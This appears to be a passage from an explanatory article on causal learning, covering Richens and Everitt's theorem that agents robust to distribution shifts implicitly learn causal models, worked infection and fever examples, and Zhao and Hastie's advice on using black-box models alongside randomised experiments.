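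The theorem covers shifts that change a variable in a way that does not depend on the others, such as setting it to a fixed value or adding a constant to it, and random mixtures of such shifts. The agent is told which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the variables that determine the reward, as when a model only makes predictions, and that the best decision depends on how the variables are distributed. If the agent has zero regret under all these shifts, then in almost every environment its decisions determine the complete causal graph, with all its probabilities, for every variable that affects the reward. If its regret is small, they determine an approximate model whose errors shrink in proportion to the regret.

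A small example shows how decisions can reveal causes. An agent gains a point for a correct alarm about an infection, loses one for a false alarm, and gets nothing if it stays silent. It should therefore raise the alarm whenever the probability of infection is above one half. Exposure infects 30 per cent of people, but an observer of the agent does not know this. The observer tells the agent that, with probability p, everyone has been exposed, and that otherwise everyone has been infected directly. The probability of infection is then

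0.3p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.7p

and the agent should fall silent once p passes 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. From that switching point, the observer can work out the 30 per cent.

The observer then repeats the test with nobody exposed. The switching point moves, which shows that exposure affects infection. If the observer instead runs the test with everyone feverish and then with no one feverish, the switching point stays the same, because fever does not cause infection. Richens and Everitt's proof extends this idea to whole graphs, including variables the agent never observes. They also used it to recover causal graphs from agents' decisions in simulations.

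Good performance on a single distribution implies nothing of the kind. At the clinic where 10 per cent of patients were infected, half of those with a fever had the infection. A model could learn these proportions perfectly without containing any information about which causes which, because

P(fever) × P(infection | fever) = P(infection) × P(fever | infection)

and the data fit either direction equally well. The difference appears only if someone gives every patient a fever. The infection rate stays at 10 per cent if infection causes fever, but would rise to 50 per cent if fever caused infection. No amount of accuracy on the clinic's own patients can settle which prediction is right.

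No real system has been shown to handle all the shifts the theorem covers, and an agent that handles only some of them need only have learned some of the causal relations. The theorem also has exceptions in specially balanced environments, for example where a variable changes how much the reward varies but not its average. Its restriction on decisions excludes most robots and other systems that act on their surroundings, though *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper whose title states the same result for such cases.

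The agent has "learned" a causal model in the sense that somebody could reconstruct the model by observing the agent's decisions under a great many shifts. This doesn't mean that its weights contain a graph that researchers could find by looking inside. Richens and Everitt hope that people will be able to extract causal models from capable systems' decisions, which would be useful in fields where the systems outperform human understanding. But the observer has to know which shifts the agent can handle, and finding that out requires tests in changed conditions.

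### Testing a model's suggestions by experiment

Zhao and Hastie stress that plots of a black box should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study. If Laura's network suggests that tutoring helps, she can toss a coin for each pupil to decide who gets it. The coin toss removes every arrow into tutoring, so no back-door paths remain, including any that nobody has thought of. She can then estimate the effect from the difference between the two groups' average grades, without a causal graph or a model.

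A black box can still make the experiment cheaper. Laura could predict each pupil's grade from attributes recorded before the tutoring, and compare how far the two groups did better or worse than predicted. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of pupils she needs in each group is about

16 × (mean squared error of the predictions) / (effect she wants to detect)²

To detect an effect of half a point, she would need about 1,020 pupils per group with the straight line, whose error was 16.0, but about 570 with the network, whose error was 8.9. She would not have to interpret the network. Because a coin flip determines who gets tutoring, a poor model would make the result less precise but would not bias it.

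Interpretation is more useful before the experiment, when Laura has to choose what to test. She has 32 attributes and probably enough money for one or two trials. Importance scores and plots can help her shortlist attributes, as they helped the mathematicians who studied knots. But these methods may miss a cause that affects the outcome through another feature.

Some experiments are impossible or unethical. Researchers can't randomly assign polluted air to Boston suburbs, for example, so they have to look for changes in pollution that happened for unrelated reasons. If a power station closed and the air improved, they could compare house prices nearby with prices in similar areas further away, before and after the closure. They would also have to check whether the closure had eliminated local jobs, which they couldn't learn from a model trained on the old records.
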